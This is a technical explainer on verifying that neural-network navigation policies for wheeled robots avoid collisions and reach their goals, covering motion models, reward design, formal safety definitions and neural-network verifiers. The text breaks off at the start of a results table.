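# Verifying that learned navigation policies for wheeled robots avoid collisions and reach their goal

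## How a learned navigation policy drives a wheeled robot

A learned navigation policy is a neural network that steers a mobile robot towards a goal and around obstacles. Engineers train the network by trial and error in a simulator, rather than writing steering rules by hand, and then load it onto a robot. At each moment, the network takes the robot's measurements and outputs one motion command. Verifying the policy means showing, by proof or by measurement, that the robot reaches its goal without hitting anything, and stating the conditions under which that holds.

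These policies usually work without a map of the obstacles and rely on little more than the robot's own sensor readings and the direction of the goal. *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tai, Paolo and Liu, 2017) described an early version, a network that takes laser readings, the distance and angle to the goal, and the robot's last velocity, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. Policies published in 2026 still take nearly the same inputs.

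### One control cycle

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used a version small enough to follow by hand. Their robot, a TurtleBot3 about 14 by 18 centimetres across, carries a LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface along a laser beam. Seven beams fan out over the front half-circle, 30° apart, and each reaches one metre. One cycle runs like this:

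1. The LiDAR delivers seven distances. Software adds the angle and the distance to the goal. These nine numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, are the network's whole input.
2. The network computes three scores, one each for "forward", "left" and "right".
3. The robot carries out the action with the highest score: 5 cm straight ahead, or a 30° turn on the spot.
4. The robot now stands or faces somewhere else, so the readings change, and the cycle starts again.

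The network in step 2 is a ReLU network. Each unit computes a sum of the previous layer's values using learned weights, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is therefore piecewise linear: its input space divides into regions, and within each region the network is a linear function, which mathematicians have good tools for analyzing.

The network has no memory, so it always gives the same command for the same readings, and the robot can end up turning left and right forever. At a distance of one metre, neighbouring beams are 52 cm apart, so a chair leg between them does not appear in the input.

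Larger designs differ mainly in how many readings the network receives and which commands it can give. *EIDA* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the LiDAR scan into 30 sectors, keeps the shortest distance in each, and adds the robot's velocity. Its network issues a command ten times a second. Each output lies between −1 and 1, and a simple formula converts it to a speed between the robot's lowest and highest permitted speeds. Tai and colleagues limited the robot to 0.5 m/s and 1 radian (57°) per second. They did not allow reversing because their laser did not cover the area behind the robot.

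The commands available to a policy limit how safe it can be. In *Machine Learning*, a tutorial published by the TurtleBot3's maker, ROBOTIS, the robot always drives at 0.15 m/s and the network picks one of five turning rates. Because the network cannot slow the robot, it can avoid a wall only by turning, however well it is trained.

### How the robot moves

To predict where a command leads, engineers use a motion model. The standard one for small robots is the unicycle model:

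x′ = v cos θ

y′ = v sin θ

θ′ = ω

Here (x, y) is the robot's position on the floor, θ is its heading, v is its forward speed and ω is its turning rate. A prime denotes a rate of change over time. Like a single upright wheel, the robot rolls only in the direction it faces, but it can turn in place.

Most wheeled robots with learned navigation policies have two driven wheels on one axle and steer by running them at different rates. LaValle's textbook section *A differential drive* gives the robot's speed as v = r(u_l + u_r)/2 and its turning rate as ω = r(u_r − u_l)/L, where r is the wheel radius, L is the distance between the wheels, and u_l and u_r are the rotation rates of the left and right wheels. When the two rates are equal and opposite, the speed is zero and the robot turns on the spot.

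Suppose the robot is at the origin, facing along the x-axis. The flat side of a wide box is 1 m ahead, and the goal is 3 m ahead, behind the box. The network outputs 0.5 m/s and a left turn of 1 radian per second, and the robot holds that command for a tenth of a second. According to the equations, it moves 4.99 cm forward and 0.25 cm to the left, and turns 5.7° to the left. The front beam now hits the box at an angle and measures 0.955 m. The goal is 2.95 m away, 5.8° to the right. The network receives these values as input in the next cycle.

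The policy, robot, sensor and surroundings form a closed loop, because every command changes the sensor readings that the policy uses to choose the next one. A command that looks harmless on its own can therefore put the robot in a position from which no later command can prevent a collision or bring it to the goal.

A car-like robot steers with its front wheels. The usual model, called the "bicycle model" because it merges each pair of wheels into one, keeps the first two equations. In the third, the turning rate can no longer be chosen freely, but equals the speed times the tangent of the steering angle, divided by the distance between the axles. The car therefore turns only while it rolls, and never more tightly than its steering allows. A TurtleBot facing a wall can pivot away from it, but a car that has no reverse gear and is too close to turn away can only stop or hit the wall.

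Both models assume that the wheels never slip sideways and that the robot reaches any commanded speed at once. According to course notes from Stanford ASL, a robotics laboratory, the no-slip assumption is useful for a grocery-delivery vehicle but not for a racing car that drifts. A robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs a metre to stop from 2 m/s, so for fast robots current speed must be included with position and heading in the state, the list of quantities that determine the robot's future motion in the model. Even then, a real robot moves somewhat differently from its model, a difference engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

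### Training by reward

The policy learns through reinforcement learning. It drives the robot through a simulated room, a formula assigns a number (the reward) to each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward. Each run, called an episode, ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time. The time limit is 200 steps in the simulations in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

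Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *FlashNav*, use a typical reward:

- +10 if the robot reaches the goal;
- −10 if it collides;
- otherwise 2 × (d_t − d_{t+1}), where d_t is the distance to the goal, in metres, at step t.

In the worked cycle above, the robot moved 5 cm closer to the goal and received a reward of 0.1. Other designers keep this reward structure but change the values. Amir and colleagues give +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, and subtract 0.001 at every step to favour short routes. ROBOTIS gives +100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision.

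Training usually also discounts later rewards; Qian and colleagues discount them by 1 percent per step. Suppose the robot receives +10 for arriving and −10 for colliding, and can either squeeze through a gap or take a collision-free detour that arrives 20 steps later. The delay reduces the detour's arrival reward from 10 to about 8.2. If the gap leads to a collision with probability p, its expected reward is 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p. Leaving the progress terms aside, the gap has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 9 percent, and a perfectly trained policy would take it. A penalty of −100 lowers that threshold to about 1.7 percent, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero, so the reward formula does not rule out collisions.

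### Why a high success rate does not rule out collisions

Training can now be very fast. In *FlashNav*, a simulated TurtleBot2 reaches a training success rate of 100 percent after an average of 16.8 seconds on one graphics card. The rate covers only the latest 100 episodes, so a policy that still collides occasionally can reach it. A policy that collides in one of every 200 episodes on average has a 61 percent chance of completing 100 in a row without a collision. The training time is also measured to the first moment the rate reaches 100 percent, so a lucky run of episodes can end the measurement early.

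The success rate also depends on the map. The same TurtleBot2 set-up succeeded in 90.8 percent of tasks on a map not used in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a larger drop for their conventionally trained baseline, from 93 percent on the training map to 74 percent on an unseen one.

A success rate does not distinguish collisions from timeouts, since a robot that runs out of time also counts as a failure. *FlashNav* lists simulation results for several methods on BARN, a public benchmark of cluttered courses. Among these, DRL-DCLPv2 succeeds in 88.0 percent of runs and KUL+FM in 85.3 percent, but DRL-DCLPv2 collides about three times as often, in 6.3 percent of runs compared with 2.0 percent.

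The more basic problem is that training covers only a tiny part of the possible sensor readings. Seven beams, each measuring up to one metre at a resolution of one centimetre, have about 100 trillion combinations of readings. As the policy improves, the robot also gets into fewer of the tight spots where an error would show. Training can therefore miss readings on which the policy makes a dangerous error. Amir and colleagues kept 780 policies that had each succeeded in at least 96 percent of training episodes, and a verifier found such readings for 752 of them.

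### Four kinds of evidence

Testing means running the policy on chosen cases and recording what happens, so its conclusion covers only those cases. *FlashNav* reports five successful runs out of five for a physical TurtleBot2 in one furnished scene, which shows that the robot can cross that scene but is weak evidence about how it would do in other rooms.

Falsification searches for failures by varying the start position, the obstacles or the sensor noise and steering towards runs that come close to a collision. One collision disproves the claim that the policy is safe, at least in the simulator. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that finding no collision does not guarantee that the policy is safe.

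Statistical estimation measures how often a policy succeeds or collides. The tester draws runs at random from stated conditions, counts the outcomes, and calculates a range for the true rate of each. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) reports a success rate of 92.6 percent for a policy that drives among pedestrians, with a 95 percent interval from 91.4 to 93.7. In 3.7 percent of the runs the robot hit a pedestrian, and in 1.9 percent it hit a static obstacle. Such a range applies only to situations drawn in the same way, and no number of collision-free runs can narrow the range for the collision rate to exactly zero.

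A formal proof covers every case in a set, including cases nobody thought to test. The set can be infinite, such as all starting positions within a square metre. But the proof is about a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings, so it applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, makes its main division between formal methods and sampling methods, and groups falsification and the estimation of failure probabilities under sampling.

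A counterexample to a requirement is a specific input or starting state for which the requirement fails. Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs and one output, which must stay below 7. The input (0, 2) produces 22, so it is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, is sound if it never declares a requirement proved when the requirement is false in the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the requirement or finds a counterexample. If a verifier is unsound, its proofs can't be relied on. An incomplete verifier is still usable, but it sometimes stops with the answer "unknown". Even a complete verifier may take too long to be practical.

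Many sound verifiers are incomplete because they over-approximate, computing a set that contains every possible value and usually some impossible ones. Suppose a robot, treated as a point, starts at the origin facing along the x-axis and holds one command for a second, with a speed between 0.4 and 0.5 m/s and a turning rate between −1 and 1 radian per second. Its possible end positions form a curved patch. The smallest axis-aligned rectangle around that patch runs from 0.34 to 0.50 m forward and 0.23 m to either side. If no obstacle touches the rectangle, the robot cannot end its move on an obstacle, and the verifier can show this using only the rectangle's four bounds. If a thin post stands at the rectangle's far left corner, the proof fails even though the robot cannot reach the post, because the corner is 0.55 m from the start and the robot drives at most 0.5 m. A tighter shape would remove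 this false alarm but require more computation.

### The tasks ahead

The table lists the steps of a full verification in order.

| Task | Takes as input | Gives as output | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Robot's shape, obstacles, goal region, time limit | A precise property to check | The property matches what people mean by a safe trip |
| Check single decisions | Network, ranges of readings | Proof or counterexample | The ranges include the dangerous situations |
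| Prove whole journeys | Network, motion model, set of starting states | Proof for all those starts, or "unknown" | The robot's position is known and the model is right |
| Add the sensor | The same, plus a sensor model and the surroundings | Proof that starts from raw readings | The sensor behaves as modelled |
| Find a certificate | Model of the closed loop | A function that separates safe from unsafe states for unlimited time | Its conditions hold everywhere, not only at sampled points |
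| Search for failures | Simulator, requirement | A failing run, or no conclusion | The simulator is realistic |
| Estimate the collision rate | Randomly drawn runs | A range for the probability | The runs resemble actual use |
| Test on hardware | Robot, test course | Measured outcomes, difference from simulation | The course resembles the place of use |
| Protect the robot while it drives | Current readings, proposed command | The same command or a safer one | A safe alternative still exists |

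## Stating what "no collision" and "reaches the goal" mean

A verifier can prove a requirement only if every run either clearly meets it or clearly fails it, and "the robot does not collide" is too vague for that. For example, a pedestrian might walk into a robot that has already stopped, or a robot might stop in a doorway when an approaching trolley is too close to brake in time. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide whether such runs count as failures before any proof can start.

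### Four meanings of "no collision"

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) defines four versions of the no-collision requirement, each with an assumption about the obstacles and a rule for who is to blame for a collision.

| Property | Requirement on the robot | Assumption about obstacles | To blame for a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
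| Static safety | Never touch an obstacle | They never move | Always the robot |
| Passive safety | Never touch an obstacle while moving | They never exceed a known top speed | The robot if it was moving, otherwise the obstacle |
| Passive friendly safety | As for passive safety, and stop only where obstacles still have room to brake | Known top speed, weakest braking and slowest reaction | The robot if it was moving or left too little room, otherwise the obstacle |
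| Passive orientation safety | While moving, never touch an obstacle that was in view when the robot chose its current curve, and never drive beyond the area then in view | Known top speed | The robot for obstacles in view, the obstacle if it came from outside the view |

Static safety suits an empty warehouse at night. Once people are about, no policy can rule out all contact, because someone walking at 1.5 m/s can catch a robot that drives at 0.5 m/s and bump into it from any side. Passive safety therefore covers only what the robot can control. If v is the robot's speed, and p_r and p_o are the positions of the robot and an obstacle, it reads:

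v ≠ 0 → ‖p_r − p_o‖ > 0

"No collision" means that whenever the robot is moving, its distance to the obstacle is greater than zero. The obstacle may turn or change speed at any moment, as long as it never exceeds an assumed top speed, V. If a cyclist rides faster than V, the proof does not cover that run.

Passive safety still permits a robot to dart in front of a trolley and halt there. Mitsch and colleagues note that such a robot may "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". Passive friendly safety rules this out by also requiring that, when the robot stands still, the obstacle must be able to stop without touching it. If the person pushing the trolley could stop in time but does not brake, the robot still counts as safe.

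Passive orientation safety is for robots that cannot see all around them. Under plain passive safety, a person walking close behind a robot can force it to stop, even when driving on would take it further away from that person. The robot that Tai and colleagues trained could not even detect the person, because its laser did not cover the area behind it. Passive orientation safety does not hold the robot responsible for collisions with anything that comes from outside its view. But the robot must be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its curve, because something may be standing just beyond the edge. This division of responsibility works on roads with lanes, where others can tell which way the robot is looking and where it will go, but people in a crowded hall often cannot tell.

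### How much room the robot needs to stop

For each property, Mitsch and colleagues found a minimum distance at which the robot may still accelerate or choose a new curve. In the static case, this distance depends on the braking strength b, the maximum acceleration A, and the reaction time ε, which is the longest possible time between the robot's decisions.

In the worst case, the robot accelerates fully for the whole reaction time and only then brakes. While accelerating, it travels εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking from that speed takes a further (v + Aε)²/(2b). The sum of the two distances, rearranged, is the condition in the paper:

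distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

A robot moving at 0.5 m/s that can accelerate at 0.5 m/s², brake at 1 m/s² and react in 0.1 s needs about 0.20 m to stop if it accelerates until it reacts. It travels 5.25 cm during the reaction time, reaching 0.55 m/s, and another 15.1 cm while braking.

If the nearest obstacle is closer than this, the robot must brake, which the rules always allow. If it is further away, the robot may accelerate for one more cycle and will still have more than v²/(2b) of free space at its new speed when the cycle ends. It can therefore always brake in time, so the guarantee has no time limit. Curves need no extra room, because a robot that drives 20 cm along an arc ends up at most 20 cm from where it started.

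To keep the arithmetic manageable, the proof compares this distance with the larger of the robot's x and y offsets from the obstacle rather than with the straight-line distance. An obstacle 0.28 m away on the diagonal is offset by only 0.198 m along each axis, so the rule forbids accelerating even though the robot has room.

If an obstacle can move, the required distance grows by how far the obstacle can travel before the robot stops. The robot in the example needs 0.1 s to react and 0.55 s to brake. In those 0.65 s, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.975 m, which raises the required distance from 0.20 m to about 1.18 m. In general, passive safety adds V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) to the static distance.

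The LiDAR on Amir and colleagues' TurtleBot reaches one metre, so a robot with that sensor and the numbers above cannot confirm that it has the 1.18 m of free space it needs. It would have to slow to about 0.41 m/s for one metre to be enough.

Passive friendly safety also adds the distance the obstacle needs to stop, τV + V²/(2b_o), where τ is the obstacle's reaction time and b_o is its braking strength. If the pedestrian takes half a second to react and then slows at 2 m/s², this adds 1.31 m, for a total of about 2.5 m. Passive orientation safety requires the same distance as passive safety from obstacles in view, and it also limits how tightly the robot can turn. A robot with a field of view of angle γ (in radians) leaves the area it can see after driving an arc of length γ times the curve's radius, so that arc must be longer than the 0.20 m the robot needs to stop. The radius must therefore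 exceed 6.5 cm if the robot sees the front half-circle, or 19.5 cm if it has a 60° camera.

A robot has to drive more slowly to meet a stricter requirement. Mitsch and colleagues calculated top speeds for a robot that brakes and accelerates at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 s. With 0.25 m to the nearest obstacle, as in a doorway, its top speed is 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but 0.12 m/s if obstacles can move at 1 m/s. A robot that brakes and accelerates twice as hard, but takes 0.1 s to react and shares the space with obstacles moving at 2 m/s, is not allowed to drive through the doorway at all.

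Errors in the robot's own data also increase the required distance. A 5 cm uncertainty in its position adds 5 cm. Reduced braking has a much larger effect. If a slippery floor halves the braking force, the 1.18 m for the pedestrian grows to about 2.2 m.

Mitsch and colleagues proved their results with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proofs hold for all values of the parameters and for any controller that respects the distance condition. A reward formula does not ensure that a neural network respects this condition, so someone has to prove that the network's commands satisfy it or check each command while the robot drives.

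### States from which a collision is unavoidable

The mistake that causes a collision usually comes before the contact. Suppose the same robot is driving at 0.5 m/s towards a wide wall 10 cm ahead, and can turn at no more than 1 radian per second. Braking in a straight line takes 12.5 cm. If the robot also turns as hard as it can, it still moves 12.2 cm towards the wall before it stops, so every available command ends in a collision. With full braking in a straight line, the robot hits the wall 0.28 s later.

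Engineers call this an inevitable collision state. It depends on speed as well as position. At 0.4 m/s the robot could stop in 8 cm, so the same spot would be harmless. A check that looks only one control cycle ahead doesn't detect the problem, because after 0.1 s of braking the robot is still more than 5 cm from the wall. A proof about whole journeys has to show that the robot never enters these states. PassAvoid, an earlier navigation scheme that Mitsch and colleagues discuss, is designed to avoid them.

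Finding the exact set of states where a collision is unavoidable is hard, because it means considering every sequence of commands the robot could still execute. Requiring the distance to stay above v²/(2b) is simpler. If obstacles are stationary, this excludes all of those states, but also some harmless ones, such as a state where the robot could swerve around a thin post.

A moving obstacle can also be unable to avoid a collision. If the robot stops in front of the trolley in the doorway when the trolley is too close to brake in time, the trolley cannot avoid hitting it. Passive friendly safety forbids the robot to create this situation.

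### From a point to the robot's outline

The calculations so far treat the robot as a point. To apply them to a real robot, engineers keep the point and enlarge every obstacle by the robot's outline, a step called inflation. For a round robot with a radius of 10 cm, each point of an obstacle becomes a disc with a radius of 10 cm, and the robot touches the obstacle exactly when its centre reaches one of these discs. The robot's heading doesn't matter because turning a round robot doesn't change its outline.

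Amir and colleagues' TurtleBot measures 14 by 18 cm and is not round. The easiest way to handle this is to replace the robot with the smallest circle that contains it, which has a radius of 11.4 cm if the robot turns about its middle. The static distance of 0.20 m then becomes 0.32 m from the robot's centre to the nearest surface. This is sound, but it rules out every gap narrower than 22.8 cm, including a 20 cm gap that the robot can drive straight through.

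Inflating the obstacles by the true rectangle keeps that gap open. But the inflated obstacle then has a different shape for each heading, so the verifier must track heading as well as position and must also check turns. In a corridor 20 cm wide, the robot is clear of both walls while it faces along the corridor, but its corners hit them if it turns on the spot. The passive safety formula above does not count this as a failure, because it applies only when the forward speed v is not zero, and v is zero while the robot turns on the spot. For a robot that isn't round, the condition has to cover turning as well as driving.

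In *Planning to Stop*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) describe the robot's body as a set of convex parts and check the clearance of the whole body throughout each motion. Their program, GeoDiff, is a route planner rather than a learned policy, but a policy for a rectangular robot has to meet the same requirement.

### The robot must also arrive

A robot that never moves satisfies all four safety properties, provided it starts clear of obstacles. A policy could therefore pass every check so far and be useless. The usual way to rule this out is the reach-avoid property, which combines arrival and safety in one statement. Let X₀ be the set of starting states, G the goal region, T the time limit, O the space that obstacles occupy, and B(x) the floor area that the robot covers in state x. The property is:

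for every start x(0) in X₀ and every permitted disturbance, there is a time t ≤ T such that x(t) is in G, and B(x(s)) ∩ O is empty for every s from 0 to t.

The arrival time t may differ between runs, but the same policy has to work for all of them. A run fails if the robot touches a chair, even if it later reaches the goal. It also fails if the robot drives safely but has not reached the goal by time T. Simulation tools can turn this kind of formula into a score that measures how close a run came to failing.

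As written, the property only covers the robot's motion until it arrives, so a robot could satisfy it by entering the goal region at full speed and still hit the wall behind it. Zheng and colleagues prevent this by requiring the robot to stop in the goal region. Their goal region limits the robot's position, heading, speed and turning rate, and every possible stopping state must lie inside it. An emergency stop on the way must be safe, but it counts as an abort, not an arrival. The ROBOTIS policy always drives at 0.15 m/s, so it cannot meet this requirement unless other software stops the robot.

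Stopping in the right place is hard. Zheng and colleagues compared planners on 139 tasks built from floor plans, with a position tolerance of 5 cm. The strongest outside planner found routes for 119 tasks, but only 13 of those routes could pass the full check, which requires safe motion and a stop inside the goal. GeoDiff, which adjusts the end of a route when the check fails there, passed on 61 tasks, within 15 seconds each.

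Mitsch and colleagues give the arithmetic for the simplest case, a straight and empty path. To stop within a distance Δ on either side of the goal, the robot must approach at a speed V_g for which V_g ε + V_g²/(2b) is less than 2Δ. For a tolerance of 5 cm and the robot in the earlier example, that means less than 0.36 m/s. They also give a time limit that the robot is certain to meet:

T > (V_g − v)/A + D/V_g + V_g/b + ε

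D is the distance to the near edge of the goal region. The terms allow for speeding up, driving there, braking and reacting. If the robot starts from rest 3 m from the goal and approaches at 0.35 m/s, any time limit above 9.6 s is enough.

Some of their theorems show only that the robot can reach the goal if it makes the right choices, while others, including the one behind this time limit, show that it always does. Verifying a learned policy requires the stronger kind, because the policy may not give the right command even when one exists.

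When people or vehicles move around the robot, even a perfect policy can't guarantee that it reaches its goal. Someone could stand in the only doorway or block each new path the robot picks. The requirement therefore has to assume some limit on this interference. For a robot crossing another vehicle's path, Mitsch and colleagues assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, so it cannot stop in the intersection.

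### When there is no map

The reach-avoid property depends on O, the space that obstacles occupy, but a policy that drives without a map may be used in buildings where O is unknown at verification time. No policy can reach the goal in every possible building, because in some of them a wall surrounds the goal. The verifier can instead check weaker requirements that involve only the sensor readings and the commands.

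One property is that the policy never chooses "forward" when the front beam detects an obstacle closer than one step. Another is that the robot never keeps turning forever. The TurtleBot's network is memoryless, so a series of turns that brings back the original sensor readings starts a loop. If nothing else has moved, a left turn followed by a right turn does this, and so do twelve 30° left turns in a row. Amir and colleagues used a verifier to search for such loops.

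A policy free of these loops can still circle a table indefinitely, so this check detects only one way of failing to reach the goal. Requiring the robot to get closer to the goal within every ten steps, say, would be too strict. If a wide box is in the way, the robot has to drive sideways or even backtrack, and without a map nobody can say how long a detour is reasonable.

### A hazard that distance does not measure

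Even a full reach-avoid proof covers only the harms its specification defines. In *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, Loštšin (2026) reported for the Estonian public broadcaster ERR that an accident on 26 October 2026 injured several people. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), the robot entered a crossing against a red light, the driver of a city bus braked sharply, and standing passengers fell before the bus hit the robot.

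The robot violated passive safety if it was still moving when the bus hit it. But the passengers fell because the bus braked, and they would have fallen even if the bus had stopped a centimetre short of the robot. In April 2020, a delivery robot in the same city ran into the wheel of a turning bus. A distance requirement forbids such a collision, but nobody was hurt.

Passive friendly safety comes closer, since it leaves the bus room to brake. To protect standing passengers, b_o would have to be a gentle braking rate, perhaps 1 m/s². A bus at 40 km/h whose driver reacts in one second would then need more than 70 m to stop. The formula allows obstacles to turn in any direction. The robot would therefore have to keep that distance from every bus, including those driving past while it waits on the pavement, which would make delivery robots unworkable in cities.

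The missing requirement is a traffic rule that forbids entering the crossing while the light is red. A policy whose only inputs are LiDAR distances and the goal's position cannot follow it. If a separate component reads the light, the proof has to assume that it reads correctly. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship Technologies, which operated the robot, said that the robot had misread the signal, and cited the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. Such an error can occur whether a learned policy or hand-written rules choose the robot's motion, and a proof that assumed a correct reading would not have covered it.

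## Checking the network's single decisions

If an obstacle is directly in front of the robot and the network outputs "forward", the robot hits it, whatever the rest of the building looks like. An engineer can check for such mistakes without a map or a motion model, because a single decision depends only on the network and its current inputs. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call these checks step-wise and consider the tools for them the most mature in the field.

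### Asking for a counterexample

A query to a verifier has two parts. The precondition sets a range for each input, which defines the situations to check. The postcondition describes the output to look for, usually the negation of what engineers want, so that the verifier searches for a failure. If an input in the range produces such an output, a sound and complete verifier eventually returns SAT (satisfiable) with that input as a counterexample. Otherwise, it returns UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which proves that the network meets the requirement for every input in the range.

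Amir and colleagues asked whether their TurtleBot's network ever drives forward into an obstacle straight ahead. The beams reach one metre, so each scaled LiDAR input equals a distance in metres. The query is:

- Precondition: the front beam measures between 0.135 and 0.185 m, the other six beams measure between 0.2 and 1 m, and the goal lies in any direction but not within immediate reach.
- Negated postcondition: the score for "forward" is higher than the scores for "left" and "right".

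The LiDAR sits at the robot's centre, so a reading below 13.5 cm would mean the obstacle already touches the robot. If the beam straight ahead reads less than 18.5 cm, driving forward leads to a collision within two steps. The other beams are limited to readings of at least 20 cm, so the robot always has room to turn instead. Two more queries place the obstacle 30° to the left or right of straight ahead, where the robot's body would still hit it.

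For a policy that outputs a speed instead of scores, the negated postcondition can be that the speed is too high for the robot to stop within the measured distance.

### Splitting ReLUs into cases

The TurtleBot's network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each. A ReLU is active when it passes its sum on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once the verifier fixes one of these cases for every ReLU, the network becomes a linear function, and linear programming, a standard optimization method, can determine whether it satisfies the query.

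Thirty-two ReLUs have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of cases. Verifiers avoid checking most of them by fixing one ReLU at a time and dropping a branch as soon as its conditions contradict each other. They also don't split any ReLU that stays in the same case over the whole input range. Marabou, the verifier in the TurtleBot study, splits ReLUs in this way and is both sound and complete. But the problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case time of every known method grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

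A toy network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to follow the calculation. Its input is the front distance d, which lies between 0.1 and 0.2 m:

h₁ = ReLU(4d)

h₂ = ReLU(5d − 0.2)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.25

The output y is the forward score minus the turn score, so the robot drives forward if y is positive. The output must stay negative over the whole range.

In this range, 4d runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and 5d − 0.2 runs from 0.3 to 0.8. Both sums are positive, so both ReLUs are active and there is only one case to check. Here y = 4d − (5d − 0.2) − 0.25 = −d − 0.05, which lies between −0.25 and −0.15, so the answer is UNSAT.

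If the range of d starts at 0 instead of 0.1, the second sum changes sign at d = 0.04, so the verifier has to consider two cases. Below 0.04, h₂ is zero and y = 4d − 0.25. Above 0.04, y = −d − 0.05 as before. In both cases y is at most −0.09, so the answer is still UNSAT.

### Bounding the output

Bound propagation avoids most of this case-splitting. It passes limits on the inputs through each layer to get guaranteed limits on the output. The simplest version uses intervals. For d between 0.1 and 0.2, h₁ lies in [0.4, 0.8] and h₂ lies in [0.3, 0.8]. The lower limit on y is then 0.4 − 0.8 − 0.25 = −0.65, and the upper limit is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.25. Because this interval contains positive values, the check is inconclusive. The upper limit combines h₁ at d = 0.2 with h₂ at d = 0.1, although d cannot have both values at once.

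One remedy is to split the input range and treat each piece separately. Two halves are not enough here, because the interval for the nearer half still reaches 0.05. Four equal slices prove the requirement:

| d | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 to 0.125 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.300 to 0.425 | −0.275 to −0.050 |
| 0.125 to 0.150 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.425 to 0.550 | −0.300 to −0.075 |
| 0.150 to 0.175 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.550 to 0.675 | −0.325 to −0.100 |
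| 0.175 to 0.200 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.675 to 0.800 | −0.350 to −0.125 |

Dividing the range of each of the TurtleBot's nine inputs into four intervals would produce 262,144 boxes, so verifiers split a box only if the bounds on the network's output for that box are too loose to determine whether the property being checked holds.

The other remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. Symbolic bounds keep h₁ as 4d and h₂ as 5d − 0.2, so most of the dependence on d cancels in the last layer, leaving y = −d − 0.05. The proof then needs no splitting.

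A ReLU that can be either active or inactive has no single linear formula, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For example, with d between 0 and 0.2, h₂ is at least α(5d − 0.2) for any slope α between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives y ≤ 4d − 0.25, which can be as high as 0.55 and so doesn't prove that y is negative. A slope of 1 gives y ≤ −d − 0.05, which is always negative. A slope of 0.8 gives y ≤ −0.09, which is the true maximum. The α-CROWN method searches for good slopes automatically, and its extension β-CROWN adds the active and inactive ReLU cases to the same calculation.

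In deeper networks, the errors of plain intervals build up from layer to layer. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives an example with only four ReLUs, where plain intervals put the output between −56 and 32 when it actually lies between −33 and about 19. More precise methods can also be far off when they are applied to a large input region without splitting it. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) reports that the verifier Neurify computed a range 11 wide for an output that varied by about 0.009.

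### How large a network verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compete every year at VNN-COMP, where all entries run on equally priced hardware with time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 13 tools, up from eight in 2025. In both years the best tools combined bound propagation on graphics cards with repeated splitting. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers.

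The benchmark closest to robot navigation is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, about nine times as many ReLUs as the TurtleBot's network. Three tools solved all 186 problems within the time limit of just under two minutes per problem, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished.

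Results for image networks, which matter for robots that steer by camera, are more mixed. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 on two small vision transformers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a false proof.

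A verifier can have bugs even when its method is sound. The competition's organizers counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN. They also counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An engineer who depends on a proof can guard against such bugs by repeating it with an independent verifier.

Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic while the robot's computer rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid on one machine and invalid on another. Requiring y to stay below −0.001 instead of zero, for example, would leave some margin for rounding error.

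### What the queries found in 780 policies

Amir and colleagues chose a network that is easy to verify. An earlier design for the same task had 64 ReLUs per layer and five actions. Theirs has 16 ReLUs per layer and three actions, and performed about as well. They trained it with three standard algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO. For each algorithm they used 52 random seeds and saved five versions per seed at different stages of training, which gave the 780 policies with success rates of at least 96 percent.

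Marabou checked six properties of every policy, three about collisions and three about endless turning. The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation.

| Violation | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
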